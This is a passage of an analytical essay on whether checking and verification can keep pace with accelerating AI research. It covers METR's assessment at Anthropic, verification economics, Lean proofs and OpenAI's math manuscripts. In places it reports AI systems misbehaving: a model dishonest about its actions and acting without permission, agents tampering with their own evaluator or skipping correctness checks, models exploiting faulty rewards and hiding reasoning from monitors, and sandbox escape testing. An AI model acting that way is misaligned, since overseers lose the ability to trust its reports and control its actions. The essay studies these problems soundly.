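METR has since extended its measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new results from METR's evaluations. The update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A team can therefore replace a saturated benchmark, but METR's update came about nine months after the report that the old suite was nearly saturated. If time horizons double every four months, the pace that Newsroom America gives, they grow almost fivefold in nine months.

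Longer tasks take more work to write and to solve. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that having one person complete a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Thirty such tasks would cost $240,000, which is little for a large AI company. Finding the time and people is harder. Each task takes four working weeks, and Lee doubts METR could find enough experienced programmers, many of whom would have to leave their jobs. If the models' horizon doubled every four months, a year later METR would need tasks eight times as long, each taking one person 32 weeks. The horizon would more than triple again before that person finished. Expert estimates of a task's length avoid the wait but are less reliable.

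Grading also gets harder. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, used ten problems in its second batch. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that two or three referees reviewed the answers to each problem and chose among four grades. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* adds that the graders met for two days to speed up a process that usually takes half a year or more for a proof. Some answers were still borderline. Referees must also grade the answers of each new model tested on such problems.

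Developers can avoid this expense by using only tasks that a program can score, but they then measure something narrower. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks and away from messy real work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged a similar limit in its assessment of Anthropic's pace, which used an index of easily checked tasks that may overstate the gain.

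### AI systems as auditors

There is good evidence that better models also make it cheaper to find faults in existing benchmarks. The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath led Epoch to correct errors that two rounds of expert review had largely missed, and Epoch could keep all but 12 of the problems. OpenAI says that its models can now inspect tasks, tests and failed attempts at a scale that used to be too expensive.

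People still made the final decisions in both audits. The agents were weakest at finding overly lenient tests, which an improvement loop can learn to exploit. The agents identified such tests as the main problem in 4.1% of SWE-bench Pro, compared with 9.4% for the engineers.

Designing a new benchmark seems to be harder for AI systems than auditing an old one. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. That judgment depends on the staff's standards, and models may improve at the task quickly. For now, laboratories can use AI to keep existing benchmarks usable for longer, but people still have to work out what new ones should measure.

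## What laboratories, firms and economic models show about the pace

A shortage of good benchmarks slows AI development only if laboratories wait for good measurements. Economic models predict what happens when checking falls behind, and figures from firms and laboratories allow a first test of those predictions. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which opened much of its internal data to METR in 2026.

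### Two costs that fall at different speeds

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe the spread of AI in terms of how fast two costs fall. The cost to automate a task falls exponentially as compute and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost to verify the work depends on human time and experience, so it can't fall nearly as fast. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

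Suppose a task costs $100 to do and $20 to check, and that the cost of doing it halves every year while the cost of checking it falls by 10% a year. After five years, the task costs about $3 to do and $12 to check, so checking has risen from 17% of the total cost to 79%. A checked result now costs about an eighth as much as before, but an unchecked one costs only 1/32 as much, so skipping the check has become more tempting.

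A firm that used to check everything can now check 1.7 times as many tasks with the same checking budget. If it does ten times as many tasks, 83% of its work goes out unchecked.

Catalini and colleagues' model predicts that less of the output will be verified, not that output will slow down. They count only the verified share as truly productive and call the rest "merely plausible", so the prediction is hard to test with figures on volume alone. They also predict that profits will move towards what stays scarce, such as reliable ground truth, proof of where something came from, and insurance against bad outcomes.

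The most disputable assumption is that people have to do the checking. In Wu and Raghunathan's experiments, a small trained judge helped a larger model solve problems, and an AI-assisted review found errors in FrontierMath that expert reviewers had missed. Catalini and colleagues object that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence", because the checker shares the blind spots of the system it checks. This is a good objection to removing people altogether, but a weaker one to the FrontierMath review, where the AI narrowed down what people had to look at and people then decided. Using AI this way can greatly reduce the cost to verify, though not to zero.

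### Whether faster research keeps getting faster

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 METR note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, introduces a paper on how AI may speed up AI research. The paper also models whether the feedback could be strong enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining.

In its simplest form, the condition compares two effects. Better AI makes research faster, but each further gain tends to take more work than the last. If a new generation of models makes research 30% faster and the next generation takes 50% more work, the wait for it will be 15% longer. If it takes only 10% more work, the wait will be 15% shorter and the loop will speed up.

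A stage that never gets faster changes the long-run result. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, after allowing for harder problems. In the right-hand column, two of the 12 months go to a stage that does not speed up.

| Generation | Everything gets faster (months) | Two months stay fixed (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
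| 2 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| 11 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 21 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

If everything gets faster, the total time is no more than 60 months, however many generations follow. This is the mathematical form of an intelligence explosion. It can't happen if two months of each generation are fixed, because every generation then takes at least two months.

But the two cases look similar at first. By the fourth generation, development is 1.95 times as fast as at the start in one case and 1.7 times in the other. Nobody could tell these apart with the data laboratories have now. An early doubling of the pace could therefore come from a runaway process or from one that will level off at six times the original speed.

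The fixed months could be spent on human review, but they could just as well be spent on a training run or a long experiment, so even a clear slowdown wouldn't show that checking had caused it.

### Counting code

Software firms are a good place to look for a backlog of unchecked work, because AI produces code more easily than other output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

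If coding became 2.8 times faster and everything else about a release stayed the same, Amdahl's law implies that coding had been about 36% of the work. The other 64% would include design, testing, review and deciding whether anyone wants the product. These figures are good evidence that something other than writing code limits how fast software reaches users, but they don't show that the limit is checking. Releases may also have grown larger, in which case counting them understates the gain.

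The figures from Anthropic are larger. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate how much more each researcher gets done. If a line of code is worth as much as before and the code is no more verbose, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone more than double each researcher's output. He presents this as his own opinion, and some colleagues disagree. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

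The assumption about the value of a line is the weak point. If the agents write twice as much code for the same job, an eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in work done. Merged code has also passed review, so reviewers now approve eight times as much, even though Anthropic has called human review a new bottleneck. Either reviewing became much faster or reviewers now look less closely at each change, and the count of merged lines would be the same in both cases.

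In September 2026, Anthropic also estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on METR's findings, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the company's data. If the trend continues, Claude would be leading internal research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

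There are two reasons for caution. Anthropic used its own models, which come from the same family as Claude, to rate how much Claude had led. A company will also tend to start by handing over the work that is easiest to hand over, which may be the easiest to check. If so, the first quarter of the work is weak evidence about the last quarter.

### Asking the people who do the work

Staff surveys produce the largest productivity estimates. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research examines a fourfold gain. On a straightforward reading, Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post considers a gain that large very unlikely.

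By October the reported productivity figure had tripled. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was double the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because people had answered with little effort and because making individuals faster does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

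People can also misjudge such gains. In a METR study from early 2025, participants overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points (METR, 2026). Surveys tend to find larger gains than field experiments do, though METR can't say how much of the difference is exaggeration.

Anthropic used a staff survey as safety evidence in its risk report of February 2026, which concluded that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that it did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before the stage Anthropic was guarding against. Much of the remaining evidence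 was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration among the report's evidence.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) replaced much of this guesswork with measurements. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

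METR worked from records, analysing Anthropic's scores rather than trying the newest models itself. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to those models.

The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

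Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's early scores understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look steeper. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

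Unreleased models have a large influence on METR's result. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. thezvi says that with released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

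A one-off jump in an index is easy to confuse with a faster rate of increase over a single year. If the index used to rise 10 points a year, a jump of 9 points plus a year at the old rate gives 19 points, the same as a rate 1.9 times as high. The next year, the index would rise 10 points after a one-off jump but 19 at the faster rate. In thezvi's view, the scores of the unreleased models rule out the single jump, but that conclusion rests on a handful of models, all tested by the company that made them.

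### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, traditionally the main source of better models. It guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI added about 0.7 to the old rate of 1, and other causes about 0.2.

The 80% is a judgement, since nobody can observe the same company working without AI. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The interviews also suggest that people still run the process. Staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, and that it can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though they described "signs of life".

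METR had reasons to expect a smaller number. Its summary, which appears in German as uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, says a clear acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have to increase remarkably to make up for both. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The result is somewhat more credible because METR didn't set out to find it.

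METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. It saw no evidence of a significant one over the next 12 months in algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments, or data. It is not confident in this assessment, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information came in. Anthropic redacted the details.

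Those four do not include human review or the quality of evaluations. Compute for experiments covers part of checking, so METR would probably have seen signs if experiments were piling up for lack of machines. The published finding doesn't address a shortage of people able to judge the results, or of trustworthy tests, which is a different kind of limit.

### What a doubling rules out

This is the strongest evidence against the claim that checking is already the binding limit on AI progress, and Amdahl's law bounds how much of the development time checking could have taken. If a development cycle became 1.9 times faster, checks that got no faster took at most 53% of its original time. That maximum is 67% at the lower end of METR's confidence interval, 36% at the upper end, and 71% for the 1.4 times speedup from all developers.

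So slow, unchanging checks probably did not already take up most of the time it takes to develop a model at Anthropic. They could plausibly have taken up 20%, as in the earlier example of a ten-day cycle. In that case, everything else would only have had to become about 2.5 times faster to produce the observed gain, and the overall speedup would still be below its 5-fold limit.

One could try to locate the limit more precisely by combining METR's figure with the staff polls. If people really did their own work 12 times as fast while the company as a whole went 1.9 times as fast, then about 48% of the original cycle did not speed up at all, and it now takes up 92% of the time. That would be a severe bottleneck. But if people were really only 2.5 times as fast, the fixed part was 20% and takes up 38% of the time now. The answer depends almost entirely on the polls, which are the least reliable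 number in the assessment. (The formula also treats progress as a matter of speed, whereas some of the gain may come from better ideas, which raise the score without shortening the cycle.)

Decisive evidence against the strong form of the thesis would show progress accelerating on a measure that the loops do not optimize, while verification capacity stayed the same. METR's result doesn't clearly meet either condition. AECI is built from benchmark scores, which laboratories follow closely. Verification capacity has probably grown too, since Anthropic can run more automatic tests and have AI review more of its code than it could a year earlier.

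The kind of task matters even more. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's own warning that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and may not extend to "messy" ones. Under the weak form of the thesis, we would expect fast progress on gradable tasks, and a doubling on those tasks is compatible with no acceleration at all on work that is hard to grade.

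METR added tasks that call for judgement when it updated its time horizon measure in November, and Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in code and mathematics, is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. But one low score doesn't show that such abilities are improving slowly. METR would have to repeat the tests with later models to measure the rate of improvement.

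The index could also understate progress. METR lists evidence that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and that AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' effect in the real world. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. But the older rate may have been unusually low, which would make the present one look more impressive than it is. The published data don't show which of these errors is larger.

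### An assessment that outsiders cannot check

METR submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. METR could disclose only that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and key intermediate measures. METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

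ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the reply of Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up the company's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. On 5 November he promised a report in the following weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

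The argument about a roadmap is reasonable, because publishing a description of what is driving the speedup could make the acceleration worse if it helped competitors. But the argument doesn't explain why a second group of outside reviewers, bound by the same confidentiality, could not repeat the analysis.

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report left out details about how much AI was speeding up research. It said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration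 that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the true value is above or below 2, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement. It matters only because companies attach safety duties to thresholds, so a small difference in an uncertain estimate can decide whether those duties apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's conclusion that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, goes further and says that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company seems to have already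 passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

METR's independence has limits too, and it discloses them. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledges that criticizing a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies. That gives it some incentive to be gentle, although in this case it published a conclusion less comfortable than Anthropic's own.

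The assessment took eleven weeks, and Anthropic finished training two more unreleased models in roughly the same period. METR could include their scores because the company kept supplying data throughout. An outside reviewer who started from a fixed set of records, as auditors usually do, would have assessed models that Anthropic's researchers had already stopped using.

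## What machine-checked proof can take over

Outside reviewers could keep up with a laboratory if a computer could check the laboratory's results quickly and nobody had to trust the people or models that produced them. Proof assistants already do this for parts of mathematics and software, and they are the best reason to think that checking results could take as little effort as generating them.

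### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checking the proofs mechanically. Much recent AI work uses one called Lean. A user first writes a statement, such as "for all whole numbers a and b, a + b = b + a". The proof can come from anywhere, including a mathematician, an automatic search or a language model's guess, but it has to end up in Lean's core language, where each step applies one of a fixed set of rules. A small part of Lean called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules.

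If a model or a faulty search program produces an invalid step, the kernel rejects the proof. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that this yes-or-no verdict removes the need to trust the model. People still have to trust the kernel and the basic axioms. The proof must also add no axioms of its own and avoid "sorry", Lean's keyword for a missing proof, but a computer can check both.

Machine-checked proof saves a lot of reading. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which runs to 249 pages and comes with a formal proof of each result, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Someone who only wants to know whether the results are true can read the formal statements and the definitions they use, and rely on Lean's kernel to check the proofs.

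### A sorting program that returns nothing

A specification is a formal statement of what a program should do. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers and writes this specification:

- For every input, each number in the output is less than or equal to the next one.

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that neighbouring numbers in the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no neighbouring numbers. The proof checker's kernel accepts a valid proof of this in a few lines, even though the program is useless for sorting.

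The repair is a second clause:

- For every input, each value appears in the output exactly as often as in the input.

With the input 3, 1, 3, the empty list now fails because 3 should appear twice. A weaker clause that only required the output to be as long as the input would allow 0, 0, 0, and one that only required the same values would allow 1, 3. The two clauses in the list above allow only 1, 3, 3, so any program that satisfies them for every input sorts correctly. It may still be unusably slow. A program that tries every order until it finds a sorted one also passes, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders.

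*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes the general problem in terms of the claim a person makes, the artefact a tool checks, and the tool's verdict. A sound tool gives a reliable verdict on the artefact, but no tool guarantees that the artefact matches the claim.

Experts make such mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how researchers translated 50 theorem statements from a leading journal into Lean and reviewed them by hand. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements. In seven other cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false as written. A larger public collection, FormalConjectures, had 3,604 formal statements by October 2026 and had needed 511 corrections.

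These figures also support the optimists, because AI systems found errors that human reviewers had missed, and no more have turned up since the researchers released the 50 statements. But the systems could compare each formal statement with a published theorem, which made the errors easier to find.

### What a proof cost before AI

The best-known verified program is seL4, the core, or kernel, of an operating system. It keeps other programs separate from one another. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that its C code meets its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The work took around 20 person-years, with 11 spent on this proof and the rest on reusable tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only about 2.2 person-years.

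Proof took so much work that it made sense only for small programs where a fault would do serious harm. The guarantee also depended on the team's assumption that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code were correct.

### Verified code from language models

Three benchmarks from 2025 tested whether language models could do this work: *A benchmark for vericoding* by Bursuc and colleagues, *VERINA* by Ye and colleagues, and *CLEVER* by Thakur and colleagues. Dafny and Verus, which appear in the table, are tools that find much of a proof automatically. Verus works on Rust programs.

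| Benchmark | Language | Task | Result | How researchers obtained or checked specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding | Dafny, Verus and Lean | Write a program and proof for a given specification | 82%, 44% and 27% solved | Translated many from other benchmarks |
| VERINA | Lean | Write programs, specifications and proofs | Proofs for under 5% of 189 tasks in one attempt each | Tested whether they accepted right outputs and rejected wrong ones |
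| CLEVER | Lean | Write a specification, then a program proved to meet it | Almost none of 161 problems completed | Required a proof that the model's version matched a hidden one written by people |

The vericoding results aren't a fair comparison of the three languages, because the tasks differed, and a translated specification may be too weak. In VERINA, the best model wrote sound and complete specifications for only about half the tasks, so models had difficulty with specifications as well as proofs.

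Proof-writing has improved quickly since those models. By October 2026, the best system had formalized the proofs of 40 of the 50 journal theorems. Earlier that year Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described how Claude had rewritten a piece of practical software, the compression library zlib, in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The theorem has the same kind of gap as the first sorting specification, since a program that returns its input unchanged also satisfies it, and ordinary tests have to rule out such a program.

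The most direct comparison of finding a solution with checking it comes from OpenAI's figures for its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalization and verification took 17 more, or 16% of the total time. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* reports that OpenAI formalized two further proofs in October, each the day after the model produced it.

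The seL4 proof took five times as much work as the kernel. seL4 and OpenAI's results involve different kinds of work, and OpenAI's figures are self-reported and cover only successes. Still, they are strong evidence that rigorous checking need not always lag behind. If someone can write the right statement, an AI system may now be able to prove it soon after finding the idea.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

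On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

About 42% of the main results in the AI-generated math papers OpenAI published have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that some results without Lean proofs may contain errors. A company representative said OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

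OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. It says its own audit found the problem, while Infobae credits outside experts.

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) looks at 38 families chosen for the fame of their problems. OpenAI's materials indicated a formal proof of the main result in 19, including the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Others had no formal proof, such as a claimed case of the Hodge conjecture, or had Lean proofs only of companion results. Xie recorded these labels without running any of the Lean code. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar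 tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard examined 30 manuscripts in his field and considered seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof.

Outside mathematicians have fully reviewed few of the results. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Outside work supports one prominent result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The claim, from OpenAI's model, is that the function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) extends the argument to a stronger bound and supplies Lean proofs. The stronger bound implies the original one, so OpenAI's claim is true if those formal statements and proofs are right. Other mathematicians are already building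 on the claim without having checked its proof, and *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) states the claim openly as an assumption.

Where there is no formal proof, AI judges can help, but they provide much less certainty. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checker called OSVerify examined eleven OpenAI preprints and found a nontrivial mistake in each, all missed by OpenAI's internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a flawed proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found an error that invalidated the proof. These cases don't show how often OSVerify misses errors or raises false alarms, but they show that several approvals from related models can be weak evidence that a proof is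 correct.

The remaining checks need experts' time. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as an editor, he would have thrown it away. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have released the Lean-checked manuscripts first. That would have given mathematicians reliable results to study while the company worked on the rest, but delayed correct results that nobody had yet formalized.

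### When the paper and the formal proof differ

A Lean proof can show that a theorem is true without showing that the argument in the accompanying paper is valid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. At x = 0 that product is −1, but the polynomial is 1. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might think the original argument was sound.

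This repair helps a user who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it misleads one who wants to check the argument. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* traces the problem to a loop in which an AI system revises its translation until Lean accepts it, even if the revisions change the argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument. The team does not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Still, anyone who reuses an estimate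 from the paper can't rely on the Lean proof to support it.

An engineer could likewise approve a change to an AI system after reading the model's explanation, even though the proof covers code that works differently. Reading the formal statement avoids this mistake but may leave the engineer with little idea why the change works. Ravi expects human understanding to become the bottleneck as AI takes over more of science, because far more investment goes into generating and formally verifying results than into explaining them.

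### Proofs of safety

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues proposed using proof for AI safety. Their approach has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee may bound the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

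Suppose an AI system proposes a controller for a chemical plant. The world model describes how valves and heaters affect the temperature, and the specification sets a maximum. The AI system also supplies a proof that the temperature has at most a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the maximum in any year. The operators can then use the controller without trusting the system that designed it.

They do have to trust the world model. If there is a 1% chance that it omits something important, such as a valve that sticks in cold weather, the overall bound on the risk rises from one in a million to about 1%. Andrew Dickson objected more broadly in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs apply to formal models and not to the physical world, and that nobody can model people or biology well enough to give strong guarantees about the threats that matter most.

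Supporters can reply that a world model may deliberately allow for uncertainty, and that a monitor can switch to a simpler, safer controller when observations contradict the model. This is a good answer for a chemical plant, where engineers understand the process well and have a safe state to return to. It is much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant that persuades people, writes software and helps design its successor. Proofs have become easier to produce since 2024, which makes the verifier more practical, but they don't provide an accurate world model or a definition of acceptable harm.

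### What laboratories could prove

Much of the software used to build AI systems has a clear specification. A compiler, for example, should produce machine code that does what the source code does. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of this property for most of its stages, shows that such proofs can work well in practice. When Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with random programs in 2011, they found errors in every compiler, but the errors they found in CompCert were all in the parts without a proof.

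A laboratory could also require a proof that a faster chip kernel computes the same result as the old one. Such a rule would have caught the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels that skipped the correctness check. Faster kernels often change the order of operations, which can change the result because computers round numbers. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. The proof's specification therefore has to state how much error is acceptable.

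Permission systems are another good candidate for machine-checked proof. Engineers could prove that no sequence of permitted actions lets an agent edit its own evaluator or test records. This would address the kind of tampering that occurred in the Darwin Gödel Machine, provided the formal model includes every route to those files.

Reviewers could then spend less time on code with proofs and more on changes that need judgement. If a third of a laboratory's changes came with adequate proofs, and all changes took equally long to review, the same reviewers could handle 1.5 times as many changes. The gain would be smaller if reviewers had to read a new specification for each change. Proof therefore saves the most time when one specification covers many changes, such as when every new kernel must match the same reference.

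Nobody has formally specified what makes a neural network more capable or better aligned. Researchers can prove narrow properties of some networks, for instance that small changes to a particular image will not alter its label, but such a proof is little evidence of whether a language model gives good advice or behaves well when nobody is watching. The Gödel machine faces the same difficulty because it requires proof. A laboratory could prove that its new training code carries out the intended algorithm exactly, but it would still have to train and test a model to find out whether the algorithm was an improvement.

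## What checking would have to cover when AI systems change themselves

Machine-checked proof works for the parts of an AI system that someone can specify exactly. A system that improves itself can also change its training data, its architecture, the tools it may use and the tests used to evaluate it. Each kind of change needs its own evidence, and its effects on capability and safety need to be judged separately, because a change that makes a system more capable can make it less safe.

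OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows why a gate needs to judge safety separately. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI cancelled the release. A gate that averaged capability and safety could pass such a model, since a 10-point gain in capability and a 4-point loss in safety average out to a 3-point gain. A gate with a minimum for each would reject it.

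### Code, data and training methods

When a system rewrites code or infrastructure, the laboratory has to show that the new version does the same job faster or more cheaply. Automatic tests require little more than machine time, and a proof can replace some of them. Tests can miss rare inputs, or rounding errors that matter only over weeks of training.

The infrastructure also includes the sandbox, the closed environment that keeps an agent away from outside systems. A faster network component could pass every functional test and still open a route to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a check in which teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to escape. Many attempts must fail before the result is reassuring. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), and a long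 training run may give agents many thousands of chances.

Changes to training data and rewards are harder to check because their effects appear only in the trained model. The laboratory has to show that the reward goes to the behavior it wants and not to a shortcut. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of OpenAI's recommendations, such as having agents and people clean the data, and adjusting graders to penalize models that exploit a test environment. One person reading a million training tasks at five minutes each would need about 40 years of full-time work. Reading a random sample of 300 takes 25 hours, but even if none of them is faulty, up to 10,000 of the million could be. Models trained with reinforcement learning tend to find the faulty tasks, because exploiting them earns reward.

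A reward can also make a model harder to supervise. Monitors often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If a grader punishes suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave that reasoning out and misbehave anyway, so OpenAI recommends hiding the reasoning from automatic graders. Faults can pass to later models too. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, OpenAI wants engineers to be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, such as generating data or grading, so that they can undo its effects.

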